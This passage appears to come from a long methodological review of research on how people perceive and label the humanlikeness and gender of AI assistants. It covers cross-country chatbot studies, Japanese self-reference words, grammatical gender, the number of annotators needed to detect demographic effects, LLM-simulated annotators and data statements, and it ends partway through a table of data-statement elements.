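Ratings of the same chatbot differ much more between countries than between women and men. People in Brazil, Egypt and India found one chatbot clearly more humanlike than people in Germany, Japan and the US did. But a person's country is a poor guide to their language background. Two Germans with the same first language may differ greatly in how well they read English. A Scot and a Texan both grew up speaking English, but in different dialects, and a Nigerian who grew up speaking Yoruba and went to school in English may read it as well as either of them.

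The language of the task matters too. People may read an assistant's replies in their first language or another one. If a study changes the language of the task along with the participants' country, its results can't show which made the difference.

### Ten countries and nine languages

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 200 Americans and 100 people from each of nine other countries chatted with GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday topics such as food. The survey was in English, German, Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Indonesian, Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese, depending on the country. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics, so the ratings reflect how it came across rather than any claims to have a body or a family.

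About 68% of participants found the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike. The countries fell into two groups:

| Countries | People | Average humanlikeness, out of 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil | 600 | 3.98 | 1.19 |
| US, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 500 | 3.29 | 1.25 |

The gap of 0.69 points is about 0.57 standard deviations, nearly five times the smallest difference between women and men that the study could have detected. The study found no difference between women and men, or between frequent and infrequent users of AI. The researchers formed the language groups after seeing the averages, which exaggerates the gap. But even if people in all ten countries gave the same ratings on average, splitting samples of this size into the six highest and four lowest averages would produce a gap of only about 0.18 points, and the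 observed gap is almost four times as large.

Age probably doesn't explain it. On the study's age curve, a 30-year-old's predicted rating is only about 0.2 points below a 48-year-old's.

Participants also explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Apart from the flow of conversation, they most often mentioned whether it understood their perspective (24%), how fast it responded (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Only 9% mentioned intelligence and 6% empathy, although 90% had rated the chatbot intelligent and 78% empathetic when asked directly. Annotators who label saved replies one at a time can't see two of the cues users mentioned most, the flow of conversation and the speed of response.

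These percentages are approximate. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two researchers who sorted 100 participants' answers by hand reached an average kappa of only 0.28. The researchers also developed the categories from Google Translate's English versions of the answers, so a remark about a Korean verb ending or a Japanese word for "I" might have been translated too poorly to get its own category.

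### One language per country

Each country had only one survey language, so no analysis of these ratings can separate the effect of speaking Japanese from the effect of living in Japan. English was the only language used in two countries. Americans and Nigerians both answered in English but fall into different groups, so the language of the task can't be the whole explanation.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that participants answered in their native language, but the researchers chose that language by country. Many Nigerians first learn Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, and many Indians first learn a language other than Hindi. The researchers' list of the personal details they collected includes religion and resistance to digital technology, but not first language or proficiency.

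Culture is another possible explanation. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally further from the US (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation was not significant (p = .127).

Translation may have changed the question. German has "menschenähnlich", which means resembling a human, and "menschlich", which can mean human or humane. Someone could find a chatbot humane without thinking it resembles a person, so the translator's choice of word could affect the average rating.

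People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Even if everyone had the same impression of the chatbot, a gap of about 0.7 would appear if seven in ten people in the higher group habitually chose a number one point higher than people in the other group would. In their second study, the researchers adjusted the length of participants' messages for language differences, but the paper describes no similar adjustment for ratings. One remedy would be to have everyone also rate the same obviously mechanical message. If Brazilians rated it higher than Germans did, part of the gap would probably be due to how they use the scale.

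Finally, GPT-4o itself may be more fluent or more formal in some languages than in others.

### Does humanlike design work only in some countries?

The second study avoids some of these problems because it compares people within each country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries and assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a local name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to a neutral, factual tone. If Brazilians tend to choose high numbers, they should do so for both versions, so subtracting one average from the other largely removes the effect of that habit.

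Overall, the most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than the least humanlike one (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). The difference was significant in Brazil, Germany and the US, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The countries grouped differently in the first study, where Brazil was with Egypt and India, and Japan was with Germany and the US.

The apparent difference between countries may be due to chance. Each country had only about 100 people per version. If the design raised ratings by 0.39 points in every country, a comparison of that size would reach significance about 62% of the time, and the effect would be significant in three or fewer of the six countries about 40% of the time. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and caution against drawing conclusions about particular countries.

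The same chatbot design may come across differently in different languages. The researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions in English, including the one to be informal. In German, informality usually means addressing someone as "du" instead of "Sie", while in Japanese it affects verb endings. A German may therefore have noticed the change in tone more than an American did, or objected to it more.

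### What a translation of Japanese leaves out

Japanese has many words for "I" that suggest different kinds of speaker, while English has only one. For *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, 201 people in Japan watched ten short, silent videos of a text chat with ChatGPT, which the researchers called "the AI". A user asked about Mount Fuji and sushi, then requested a story about a day at the seaside. The conversations were nearly the same apart from the word for "I". After each video, participants said whether the AI seemed feminine, masculine, a mixture of both or genderless, then judged its age and described the kind of person it brought to mind.

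| Word for "I" | How the AI tended to come across |
|---|---|
| watashi, written with a Chinese character | Mixed or genderless, sometimes feminine |
| watashi, written phonetically | More feminine, but still mixed for some people |
| atashi | Feminine |
| boku or ore | Masculine |
| uchi | Feminine, young, casual and often rural |
| washi | Masculine, older and casual |

"Washi wa sushi ga suki desu" and "Atashi wa sushi ga suki desu" both translate into English as "I like sushi", but a Japanese reader will probably imagine an old man saying the first and a woman saying the second. An annotator who reads only the translation can still see that the assistant claims to like something, and can label its humanness on that basis. Translated replies may therefore be good enough for labelling what an assistant claims about itself, but not for labelling its perceived gender.

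Even a transcript in Roman letters would hide the difference between the two spellings of "watashi" in the table. They sound identical, but participants judged them differently (χ² = 25.92, p < .001). The evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears, because the test treated the answers about one spelling as if they had no sampling error, although they also came from a sample of about 200 people. Accounting for that error would roughly halve the statistic and give a p-value of about .03 after correction for the researchers' six comparisons. The differences between words such as "atashi" and "ore" are large enough that this problem hardly affects them.

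Participants came from Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and Kinki, the region around Osaka and Kyoto. People in Kinki did not find "washi" less masculine than "boku" and "ore", although the researchers expected them to, because older women in rural areas have traditionally used "washi" too. People in Kanto, however, found "washi" slightly less masculine than "ore" (p = .048). People in Kinki felt a little more similar to an AI that called itself "uchi", averaging 2.08 out of 5 compared with 1.76 in Kanto (p = .022), but this was one of five such comparisons.

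These results are weak evidence about dialect because the researchers recorded where participants lived but not how they spoke. They also treated Kinki as rural, even though it includes Osaka. They tested the words for "I" separately within each region, so a significant result in Kanto and none in Kinki doesn't show that the two regions differ.

An assistant's voice can affect its perceived gender more than the word it uses for itself. In *Inter(sectional) Alia(s)*, Fujii, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) played three ChatGPT voices to 204 Japanese participants. The voices referred to themselves in seven ways, including by the name "AI" and by leaving out "I". The researchers found strong evidence that participants judged gender by the voice, although some ways of saying "I" made the gender less clear.

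Leaving out "I" is normal in Japanese. Fujii and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 minutes of conversation in which speakers omitted about 84.5% of the first-person subjects they could have used. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had told ChatGPT to include the word in every reply, so participants saw it more often than they would in ordinary conversation. Researchers who count first-person pronouns as a humanlike behaviour could also score a Japanese assistant much lower than an English one that sounds just as human.

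### When "she" is only grammar

English speakers choose whether to call an assistant "she" or "it". In many languages, the choice depends partly on grammar. German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and pronouns normally match the noun. The same robot can be "der Automat" (he), "die Maschine" (she) or "das System" (it). A German who writes "sie" about an assistant may think of it as a woman, or may just be matching the pronoun to "die KI", the German term for AI. In Farsi, one word covers both "he" and "she", so the pronoun doesn't show whether the speaker thinks of the assistant as male or female.

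Abercrombie and colleagues' 2021 pronoun counts would mean something different in German and would be impossible in Farsi. The same is true of AnthroScore, which compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" with that of "it". In German, a high score might mean only that the writer had chosen a masculine or feminine noun.

Grammatical gender might also affect how people imagine a machine. Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, showed pictures of 15 robots to 41 German speakers and 41 people who spoke only English. Participants rated each robot from 0 (male) to 100 (female). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = .081), but a result this close to significance is poor evidence that they were the same. The p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which a study of this size would probably miss. The groups also differed in more than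 language, since the German speakers were mostly students and the English speakers came from a paid online panel.

Roesler and colleagues' second study is more informative because it kept the language and country the same. They showed four robots to 111 Germans and called them machines (feminine in German), automata (masculine) or systems (neuter). The average ratings barely differed, at 42.2, 43.7 and 43.6 respectively. When participants named the robots, however, they chose male names 35 times with the masculine noun, 24 times with the feminine one and 18 times with the neuter one (p = .055). Each person named four robots, but the test treated every name as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

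Mahajan and Durgin (2025), in *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects*, separated first language from the language of the task. They chose 82 English nouns whose German and Spanish translations have opposite genders. Native German speakers and native Spanish speakers, all fluent in English, rated the English words on scales such as weak to strong, which earlier research had linked to femininity and masculinity. If grammar shapes people's ideas of objects, each group should rate the nouns that are masculine in its own language as stronger. A general habit of choosing high numbers would affect ratings of masculine and feminine nouns alike, so it would cancel out.

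They found no such pattern in the ratings of 194 people, nor in a further study in which people rated words in their own language. In both, the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect. In *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition*, however, Fatemi, Mertins and Schroeder found that the adjectives German speakers used to describe objects tended to follow the grammatical gender of the German nouns, while those of Farsi speakers did not. Describing an object may bring its German noun to mind more readily than rating it does, but this would need testing.

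The evidence that grammatical gender affects what people imagine is therefore mixed when they use their own language, and weaker when they work in English. The two annotators of 2021 were fluent in Spanish and English, but there is little reason to think that Spanish grammar affected how they read English replies, especially since nobody asked them to label gender. Assistants differ from ordinary objects, though, because an assistant with a name and a voice gives people other reasons to think of a woman or a man.

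Surveys in two languages, such as Fortunati and colleagues' survey about Alexa in the US and Italy, raise further difficulties. Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, so researchers have fewer to count.

For a companion paper, *Do People Perceive Alexa as Gendered?*, Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues (2022) asked students in both countries for the first three words that Alexa brought to mind. Few of the words referred to gender. Italians gave 84% of the answers in the category "virtual assistant", and Americans gave 77% of those in the category "digital helper". This difference may reflect how companies advertise the product in each language rather than how people imagine it. The students also differed in their experience with Alexa, as 47.7% of the Americans owned an Alexa device, compared with 25.2% of the Italians.

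### Italians, Swedes and a robot in Barcelona

In *Do Your Expectations Match?*, De Cet, Cvajner and colleagues (2024) tested 24 Italians and 24 Swedes in English, which was nobody's first language. Half of the participants looked at pictures of robots and chose a voice for each. The others heard four voices and chose a robot for each. The researchers found one significant difference between the nationalities. Of the 12 Swedes who chose robots, 8 matched a high-pitched male voice with Nao, a small humanoid robot, while the Italians had no clear favourite.

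The paper gives a p-value of .001 for this difference, but the published statistic (χ² = 11.4, three degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .01. If the researchers tested each of the four robots and four voices for a difference between nationalities, correcting for eight tests would raise the p-value to about .08. Participants' gender made no significant difference, though with groups this small the study could have missed a large one.

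In interviews, some Swedes proposed a genderless voice, while Italians tended to find gendered ones more comfortable. Some Italians said it was hard to imagine a genderless robot because their language is so gendered. De Cet and colleagues suggest that grammar may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Attitudes to gender roles could explain it equally well, since Swedes also objected that female voices for cleaning robots reinforce stereotypes. The opinions of such small groups are also not very stable, as Swedes who saw pictures first preferred a monotone voice, while those who heard voices first preferred an expressive one.

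In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people in Barcelona speak to a robot in the language of their choice. Fourteen chose Catalan, ten Spanish and ten English. Either a person or a language model wrote the robot's replies, and participants had to say which. They were right 52% of the time, close to chance, and answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers saw no pattern by preferred language, but they judged this from charts, without a statistical test. In Spanish and English, only five people met each kind of operator. Preferred language is also not necessarily a person's first language, since someone might choose English for practice. The robot used different speech-recognition software for each language, so it may have understood some participants better than others.

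### The comparisons that are missing

The review by Perugia and Lisy includes an experiment in which a female or male robot used standard speech, an accent or a dialect. Participants judged the robot's competence, likability and social skills, but not how human it seemed.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What differed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Ten countries | Language of the task, translation, possibly rating habits |
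| *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* | Two regions of Japan | Possibly dialect, which nobody measured |
| Roesler and colleagues, first study | German speakers and English monolinguals | Recruitment, number of languages spoken |
| Mahajan and Durgin | Speakers of German and Spanish | Country, though the choice of nouns largely cancels its effect |
| Fatemi and colleagues | Speakers of German and Farsi | Language of the task |
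| Fortunati and colleagues | Students in the US and Italy | Language, ownership of Alexa |
| De Cet and colleagues | Italians and Swedes | First language, attitudes to gender |
| Hriscu and colleagues | Preferred language | Speech-recognition software |

None of these studies compared how first-language and second-language readers labelled the same assistant replies, so they provide no direct evidence on whether second-language annotators label humanness differently, or less consistently, than people who grew up with the language. They also didn't compare annotators with different levels of proficiency, which few annotation papers report, or annotators who spoke different dialects of the language they were reading.

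Researchers could test this directly by having the same English replies labelled by people who grew up with English in several countries, and by people in one country whose English ranges from basic to fluent. Some replies would contain idioms, and others only plain claims, such as the assistant saying it has a sister. If second-language readers miss cues, their labels should differ from other readers' mainly on the replies with idioms. If the labels differ just as much on the plain claims, the cause is more likely to be how these readers interpret the guidelines or where they set the threshold for applying a label.

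The test would need to measure more than agreement. Suppose that 30 of 100 replies deserve a humanness label, and that two second-language annotators each miss six of them but make no other mistakes. Each will report a rate of 24%. If their misses are independent, they will disagree on about ten replies and their kappa will be about 0.74. If they miss the same six, perhaps because they learned English from the same textbooks, their kappa will be 1. Only a comparison with readers who know the idioms would reveal the six missing labels.

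## How can an effect of demographics be told apart from individual differences?

Suppose a woman labels 32 out of 100 assistant replies as humanlike and a man labels 27. Gender might explain the gap, but two women could easily differ by as much. To attribute the gap to gender, a researcher has to know how much people of the same gender differ, which takes far more annotators than most labelling projects have.

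### What goes into one label

A common statistical model adds up the influences on each label:

log-odds of answering "humanlike" = average + reply + group + annotator

The reply term is high for a reply that mentions a sister and low for a weather forecast. The group term is the same for everyone of a given gender or first language, and the annotator term is one person's remaining tendency to answer "yes", beyond the group term. The label also depends on chance, so someone whose log-odds are 0 will answer "yes" half the time and might answer differently on another day.

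A mixed-effects model estimates the gap between groups directly. It treats replies and annotators as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. In its basic form, it also assumes that the gap between groups is the same for every reply. If second-language readers miss idioms but recognise plain claims, the model needs another term for how each group responds to each kind of reply.

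In the 2021 study of Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, both annotators were women, so any effect of their gender was the same in every label. If women in general label five more replies per hundred as humanlike than men do, the study's average includes those five extra labels. The kappa of 0.67 between the two women reflects their individual differences and chance.

Replacing one of them with a man would not have solved the problem:

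gap between one woman and one man = gap between women and men + difference between these two individuals + chance

The study could not have separated the effect of gender from individual differences using only the difference between two annotators. If the rate of answering "humanlike" has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among people of the same gender, two of them picked at random will differ by at least 5 points about 72% of the time. Having the same two people label more replies would not help, because it would only measure their rates more precisely.

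Two annotators of the same gender are also too few to show how much individuals vary. A 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two people runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it.

### How many annotators would it take?

Suppose women's average rate really is 5 points higher than men's, and rates within each gender have a standard deviation of 10 points. A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The number of annotators it needs is:

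annotators per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)² = 2 × 7.85 × (10 / 5)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes that annotators' rates vary equally within the two groups and that the annotators are a random sample of each group. It also assumes that they work independently, without meeting to settle difficult cases. Finally, it assumes that everyone labels the same replies, and enough of them that chance hardly affects anyone's rate.

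When each annotator labels fewer replies, chance spreads their rates of answering "yes" further apart. Without chance, the variance of these rates is 0.10² = 0.01. If annotators answer "yes" about 30% of the time, chance adds at most 0.3 × 0.7 / (number of replies per annotator) to that variance. The table shows the resulting numbers.

| Replies per annotator | Annotators per group | Labels in total |
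|---|---|---|
| 20 | 129 | 5,160 |
| 100 | 76 | 15,200 |
| 300 | 68 | 40,800 |
| No limit | 63 | – |

Someone who pays per label should therefore hire many annotators and give each a short list of replies. But a gap between groups found on 20 replies may not appear on others, and training 258 people costs more than training 136.

The number of annotators needed depends more on the size of the gap than on the number of replies. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take 252 annotators per group even with unlimited replies, while ten per group would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Effects of combined characteristics are even harder to detect. Testing whether the gap between women and men is 5 points wider among second-language readers than among first-language readers would take 126 people in each of four groups, or 504 altogether.

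The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption. It seems to be nearer 15 in the best comparable data, which are about sexism. With a standard deviation of 15, a study would need 142 annotators per group to detect a 5-point gap.

### Sexist tweets and the missing 8%

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) fitted a mixed-effects model to data from a 2024 competition in detecting sexism. Six people labelled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not, and about 650 annotators remained after the analysts removed rare demographic categories. The model had terms for the tweet, its language, the annotator, and the annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

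They report a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for languages. In this kind of model chance has a fixed variance of 3.29, so the total is 42.85 and the shares are:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The tweet | 79% |
| The individual annotator | 13% |
| The tweet's language | 1% |
| Chance | 8% |

The paper's abstract attributes 8% of the variance to demographic factors, but that figure is the share due to chance (3.29 / 42.85). The total variance doesn't include the demographic terms, so it can't be used to measure how much they contribute.

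Women's log-odds of answering "sexist" were 0.055 higher than men's, a difference that was not significant. If half the annotators were women, gender would contribute a variance of (0.055 / 2)², or about 0.002% of the total.

Some other characteristics had much larger coefficients. Annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of answering "sexist" that Europeans had, and Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators. These estimates have to be read together because they multiply to about 0.3 for a Black annotator living in Africa. The model therefore predicts fewer "sexist" labels from that annotator than from a white European, the opposite of what one would conclude from the ethnicity estimate alone.

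Mohammadi and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that ignored differences between individual annotators and tweets. Every demographic coefficient in that model, including gender, had a p-value below .001, but gender and age were no longer significant in the mixed-effects model. Counting labels instead of people can make demographic effects wrongly look significant in this way, though this comparison probably exaggerates the problem. With around 40,000 labels, the simpler model's gender coefficient of 0.020 should have had a standard error of about the same size, so the weights that the researchers gave to rare groups must have helped make its p-value too small.

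The 15-point estimate comes from the same variances, converted from log-odds into each annotator's rate of answering "sexist" across all the tweets. The weights may have affected this estimate too, so it is rough.

### Offensive comments and polite emails

Other studies report coefficients or prediction scores rather than shares of variance. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited annotators to match the US population by sex, age and race. They had 262 people rate how offensive Reddit comments were and 506 rate how polite workplace emails were, both on five-point scales.

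Women rated the comments 0.02 points less offensive than men did (p = .287) and the emails 0.04 points less polite (p = .002). Black and Asian annotators differed more, with Black annotators rating the emails 0.19 points more polite and the comments 0.18 points more offensive.

The analysis had a term for each comment or email but none for the annotator, so it treated one person's 50 ratings as if 50 people had given them. If ρ is the share of leftover variation due to stable differences between annotators, the correct standard error is roughly √(1 + 49ρ) times the published one. The gender gap in politeness stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 3%. If ρ were 10%, the gender gap's p-value would be about .20, while the gap between Black and Asian annotators would still be significant, with a p-value of about .01. A ρ of 10% is plausible, since stable differences between annotators in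 the sexism data were larger than chance.

Even if the gender gap in politeness is real, it accounts for only about 0.04% of the variation that remains after removing differences between emails. A researcher with 25,000 ratings can detect a gap too small to make a practical difference to a dataset's averages.

### Does it help to know who the annotator is?

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared groups with individuals by trying to predict people's labels. They combined five datasets, including the two from Pei and Jurgens, with 2,614 annotators in total. In one of the others, which is close to assistant annotation, 104 people judged whether each of 350 conversations with a chatbot was safe.

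The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 to predict the label that a particular annotator gave a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new instead, demographics barely helped on any of the five tasks.

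The small improvement for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. There was no consistent improvement for combinations that many annotators shared.

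This is strong evidence that demographics are little help in predicting how one person will label one text, but it is weaker evidence about group averages. If women's politeness ratings are 0.04 points lower than men's, the most likely rating for almost any email is the same for both, so knowing the gap does not help a model predict individual ratings. These results are therefore compatible with small average differences between groups.

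### Gender, or attitudes that go with it?

Demographics might matter only because they are associated with people's attitudes and experiences. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues tested this in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024). They had 43 annotators in the UK label 1,600 social media posts for sexism or misogyny and answer questions about authoritarianism, support for social hierarchies, and hostility to women's demands for equality.

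Annotators who scored high on authoritarianism labelled more posts as sexist than those with moderate scores did, while those who scored high on either of the other two scales labelled fewer. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = .039). The gender difference was significant before correction (p = .032) but not after (p = .073).

The estimates don't support the conclusion that attitudes matter and gender doesn't. Men's odds of labelling a post as sexist were 3.2 times women's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.2 before correction. This estimate is large but very uncertain, which is normal for a sample of 19 women and 24 men. If the standard deviation is 10 points, as assumed earlier, a study of this size would need a gap of almost 9 points to have 80% power.

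The attitude results also have problems. Annotators with "high" authoritarianism scores differed significantly from those with moderate scores, but annotators with "very high" scores did not. Agreement among the annotators was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02), so some may not have read the posts carefully.

The gender estimate compares men and women with the same attitude scores, which is a different question from how men and women compare overall:

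overall gap = gap at equal attitudes + (difference in attitude × effect of attitude on labels)

In an invented example, the share of replies labelled humanlike is 5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Women also score 0.4 points higher on a scale measuring belief that machines could have feelings, and each point on that scale adds 5 percentage points to the share an annotator labels humanlike. Attitudes then account for 2 of the 5 percentage points. Those 2 points matter to a psychologist who wants to explain the gap, but someone deciding whether an all-female team would inflate the figures needs the full gap, whatever its cause.

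The avatar study by Reina and colleagues shows how difficult it is to separate an effect of demographics from individual differences. Women and men did not differ significantly on any of its five measures. Non-binary participants gave the avatars lower ratings than the others did. After the researchers adjusted for prejudice, this gap was no longer significant for likeability or two personality traits, but it remained for attractiveness and willingness to interact.

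Prejudice may explain part of the gap, but the adjustment doesn't establish that. Non-binary participants averaged 0.67 on hostility towards men, compared with 2.84 for men and 2.44 for women, so the study had few people with similar attitudes to compare across groups. Participants also answered the prejudice questions after rating the faces, when many could have guessed that the study was about gender.

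The questions may have measured something besides prejudice. Participants who were more hostile towards men gave the avatars higher ratings in general, and Reina and colleagues suggest that some people tend to give high answers to everything. If so, adjusting for "prejudice" also adjusts for this tendency, and that alone could shrink a gap between groups.

Pei and Jurgens argue that differences between groups on subjective tasks are valid differences in view, which researchers should represent in their data. They found that people with degrees rated the same emails about 0.14 points less polite than people who had only finished high school did, and suggest that social status affects how polite a message seems. In this explanation, they use education as a stand-in for experience. Their disagreement with Orlikowski and colleagues is therefore mainly about whether four facts from a questionnaire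 capture enough of that experience to be useful.

### Can a language model stand in for a missing group?

Recruiting 63 people per group is expensive, so researchers have tried simulating annotators with sociodemographic prompting. If this worked, a team of two women could add simulated male annotators.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested it with 23 open-weight models on ratings of politeness, offensiveness and intimacy. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible ratings with how the real members of a group had rated the same text:

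similarity = 1 − (probability that has to move × number of steps it has to move) / 4

A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers then checked whether naming a group in the prompt raised or lowered the model's similarity to that group.

In one of their examples, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that objected to politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. The table shows the ratings, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), alongside Llama 70B's answers.

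| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, prompted as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, prompted as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, no group named | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The prompt raised similarity from 0.76 to 0.91 for the men but only from 0.64 to 0.67 for the women, because the model gave the women a single opinion when the real women disagreed. Four people are too few to represent a gender, but the example shows that a prompt can make a model more similar to a group and still misrepresent it.

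Across all the texts, naming a group in the prompt tended to move models' labels closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness labels, where naming two characteristics together made it worse. When the prompt named no group, models matched white, college-educated annotators best and matched women and men about equally well. Asking a model to label as a member of a minority group may therefore match that group's labels less closely than naming no group.

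*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) found more encouraging results for toxicity. It tested every combination of the available characteristics on five small models, and four of the five agreed better with human annotators when the prompt named one to three characteristics. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. However, eight characteristics form 255 combinations, and the best of that many will usually look better than the baseline partly by luck.

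The same method often lowered performance on other tasks. For politeness, four of the five models did best without demographics, and adding race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. For offensiveness, adding age or gender made most models worse. A researcher would have to know in advance which characteristics help with which model and task, and nobody has published that information for humanness.

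Prompts may be more useful when they include annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. When Jiang and colleagues gave the model FLAN-T5 a short description of both for each annotator, its score for predicting individual labels rose from 60.9 to 64.7. But when they trained Llama 3 on the same kind of description, its score fell from 50.3 to 43.4.

Simulated annotators also tend to agree with each other more than real ones do. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2 play each of six real annotators and label tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.58 and 0.81 among the simulated annotators, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, and 0.35 among the real ones.

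That similarity would be especially damaging in a study of group differences, because labels from a thousand women simulated by one model are closer to repeated labels from one annotator than to labels from a thousand women. If simulated annotators' rates varied with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 10, the sample-size formula would give only 6 per group, and a small quirk in how the model simulates women would look like a well-established difference.

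A model's confidence also doesn't reliably indicate when its label differs from every human annotator's. In *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), when models chose a label that no human annotator had given to the same text, the larger of the four models were more confident than the smaller ones.

Most of these studies used open models of modest size, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Even with a better model, a team would still have to recruit real men to find out whether simulated men label like them, and if it has enough real men for a proper check, it may no longer need the simulation.

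### From sexism to humanness

If gender strongly affected how people label text, we would expect to see the effect in labels of sexism. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that demographic effects are strongest when the text is about the annotators' own identity. The large sexism study found almost no gap between women and men, and the small one could not measure the gap well. An assistant's claim to have a sister has much less to do with the annotator's gender, so a large gap in humanness labels would be surprising.

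Perceived gender is closer to annotators' own identity than politeness is. In the chats that Fadaei and colleagues ran, the estimated gap was about 3% of the scale's length for perceived gender and 1% for politeness, though both estimates are uncertain.

Large individual differences are more likely to carry over. Annotators in Ibrahim and colleagues' study agreed on sentience (alpha of 0.27) about as well as people agreed on the offensiveness of Reddit comments (0.29). They agreed much less on empathy. These figures don't show whether the disagreement arose because some annotators were stricter than others or by chance, but the annotator term in the model would.

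The 79% share for content depends on which texts the researchers chose, so it should not be applied to other sets of texts. If a set mixes weather forecasts with claims to have a family, differences between the replies will explain a large share of the variation in labels. The annotators' share will be larger in a set made up entirely of borderline cases, such as "Sorry, I was miles away!"

Different attitudes will also matter for labels of humanlikeness. Hostility to feminism is unlikely to lead an annotator to call a timer humanlike, but a belief that machines could have feelings, or a dislike of chatbots that pretend to have them, plausibly could. Measuring those beliefs on a separate day from the labelling would avoid some of the doubts about the avatar study.

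These studies offer very little evidence about language background. None of the analyses of offensiveness, politeness and sexism included annotators' first language or proficiency, although Pei and Jurgens cite research in which being a native speaker affected agreement about politeness. Only 24% of the annotators of English tweets in the sexism data lived in English-speaking countries, and Mohammadi and colleagues assumed that the others were fluent. Their 1% share for language refers to the language of the tweets and is based on only two languages, too few to estimate variation well.

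## What does a data statement disclose, and what does it leave out?

Researchers can study the effect of annotators' first language only if someone records it, and a data statement is one place to do that. The data statement in the 2021 study of Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri discloses more about its annotators than most papers do. But it doesn't clearly state the first languages of the two women who annotated the data, and it attributes the assistants' replies to the wrong people.

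### From nine elements to seventeen

Bender and Friedman modelled data statements on the way medical researchers and psychologists describe the people they study. A doctor needs to know who took part in a trial to judge whether its results apply to a particular patient. To show what can go wrong with language data, they imagine a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American program for spotting disease outbreaks in tweets. The developers of one component had trained it only on edited American and British English, so it discards most local tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have given the hospital a warning.

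Their 2018 schema had nine elements. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) expanded it to 15 in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, and McMillan-Major and Bender expanded it to 17 in 2024. Work on the second version included a comparison with datasheets for datasets, a similar scheme for machine-learning data of all kinds (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024, *Data Statements*).

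| Element in the 2024 schema | What it covers | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Title, creators, version and citation | 2021 |
| Executive summary | The main facts in 60 to 100 words | 2021, replacing a "short form" |
| Curation rationale | Which texts the dataset contains, and why | 2018 |
| Documentation for source datasets | Links to statements for any data reused | 2018 |
| Language varieties | Language and dialect, as a standard code and in prose | 2018 |
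| Language user demographic | Who produced the language | 2018 |
| Annotator demographic | Who labelled it and who wrote the guidelines | 2018 |
| Linguistic situation and text characteristics | Time, place, speech or writing, audience, genre, topic | 2018, as two elements |
| Preprocessing and data formatting | Changes to the texts, such as removing names | 2021 |
| Capture quality | Problems with recording or transcription | 2018 |
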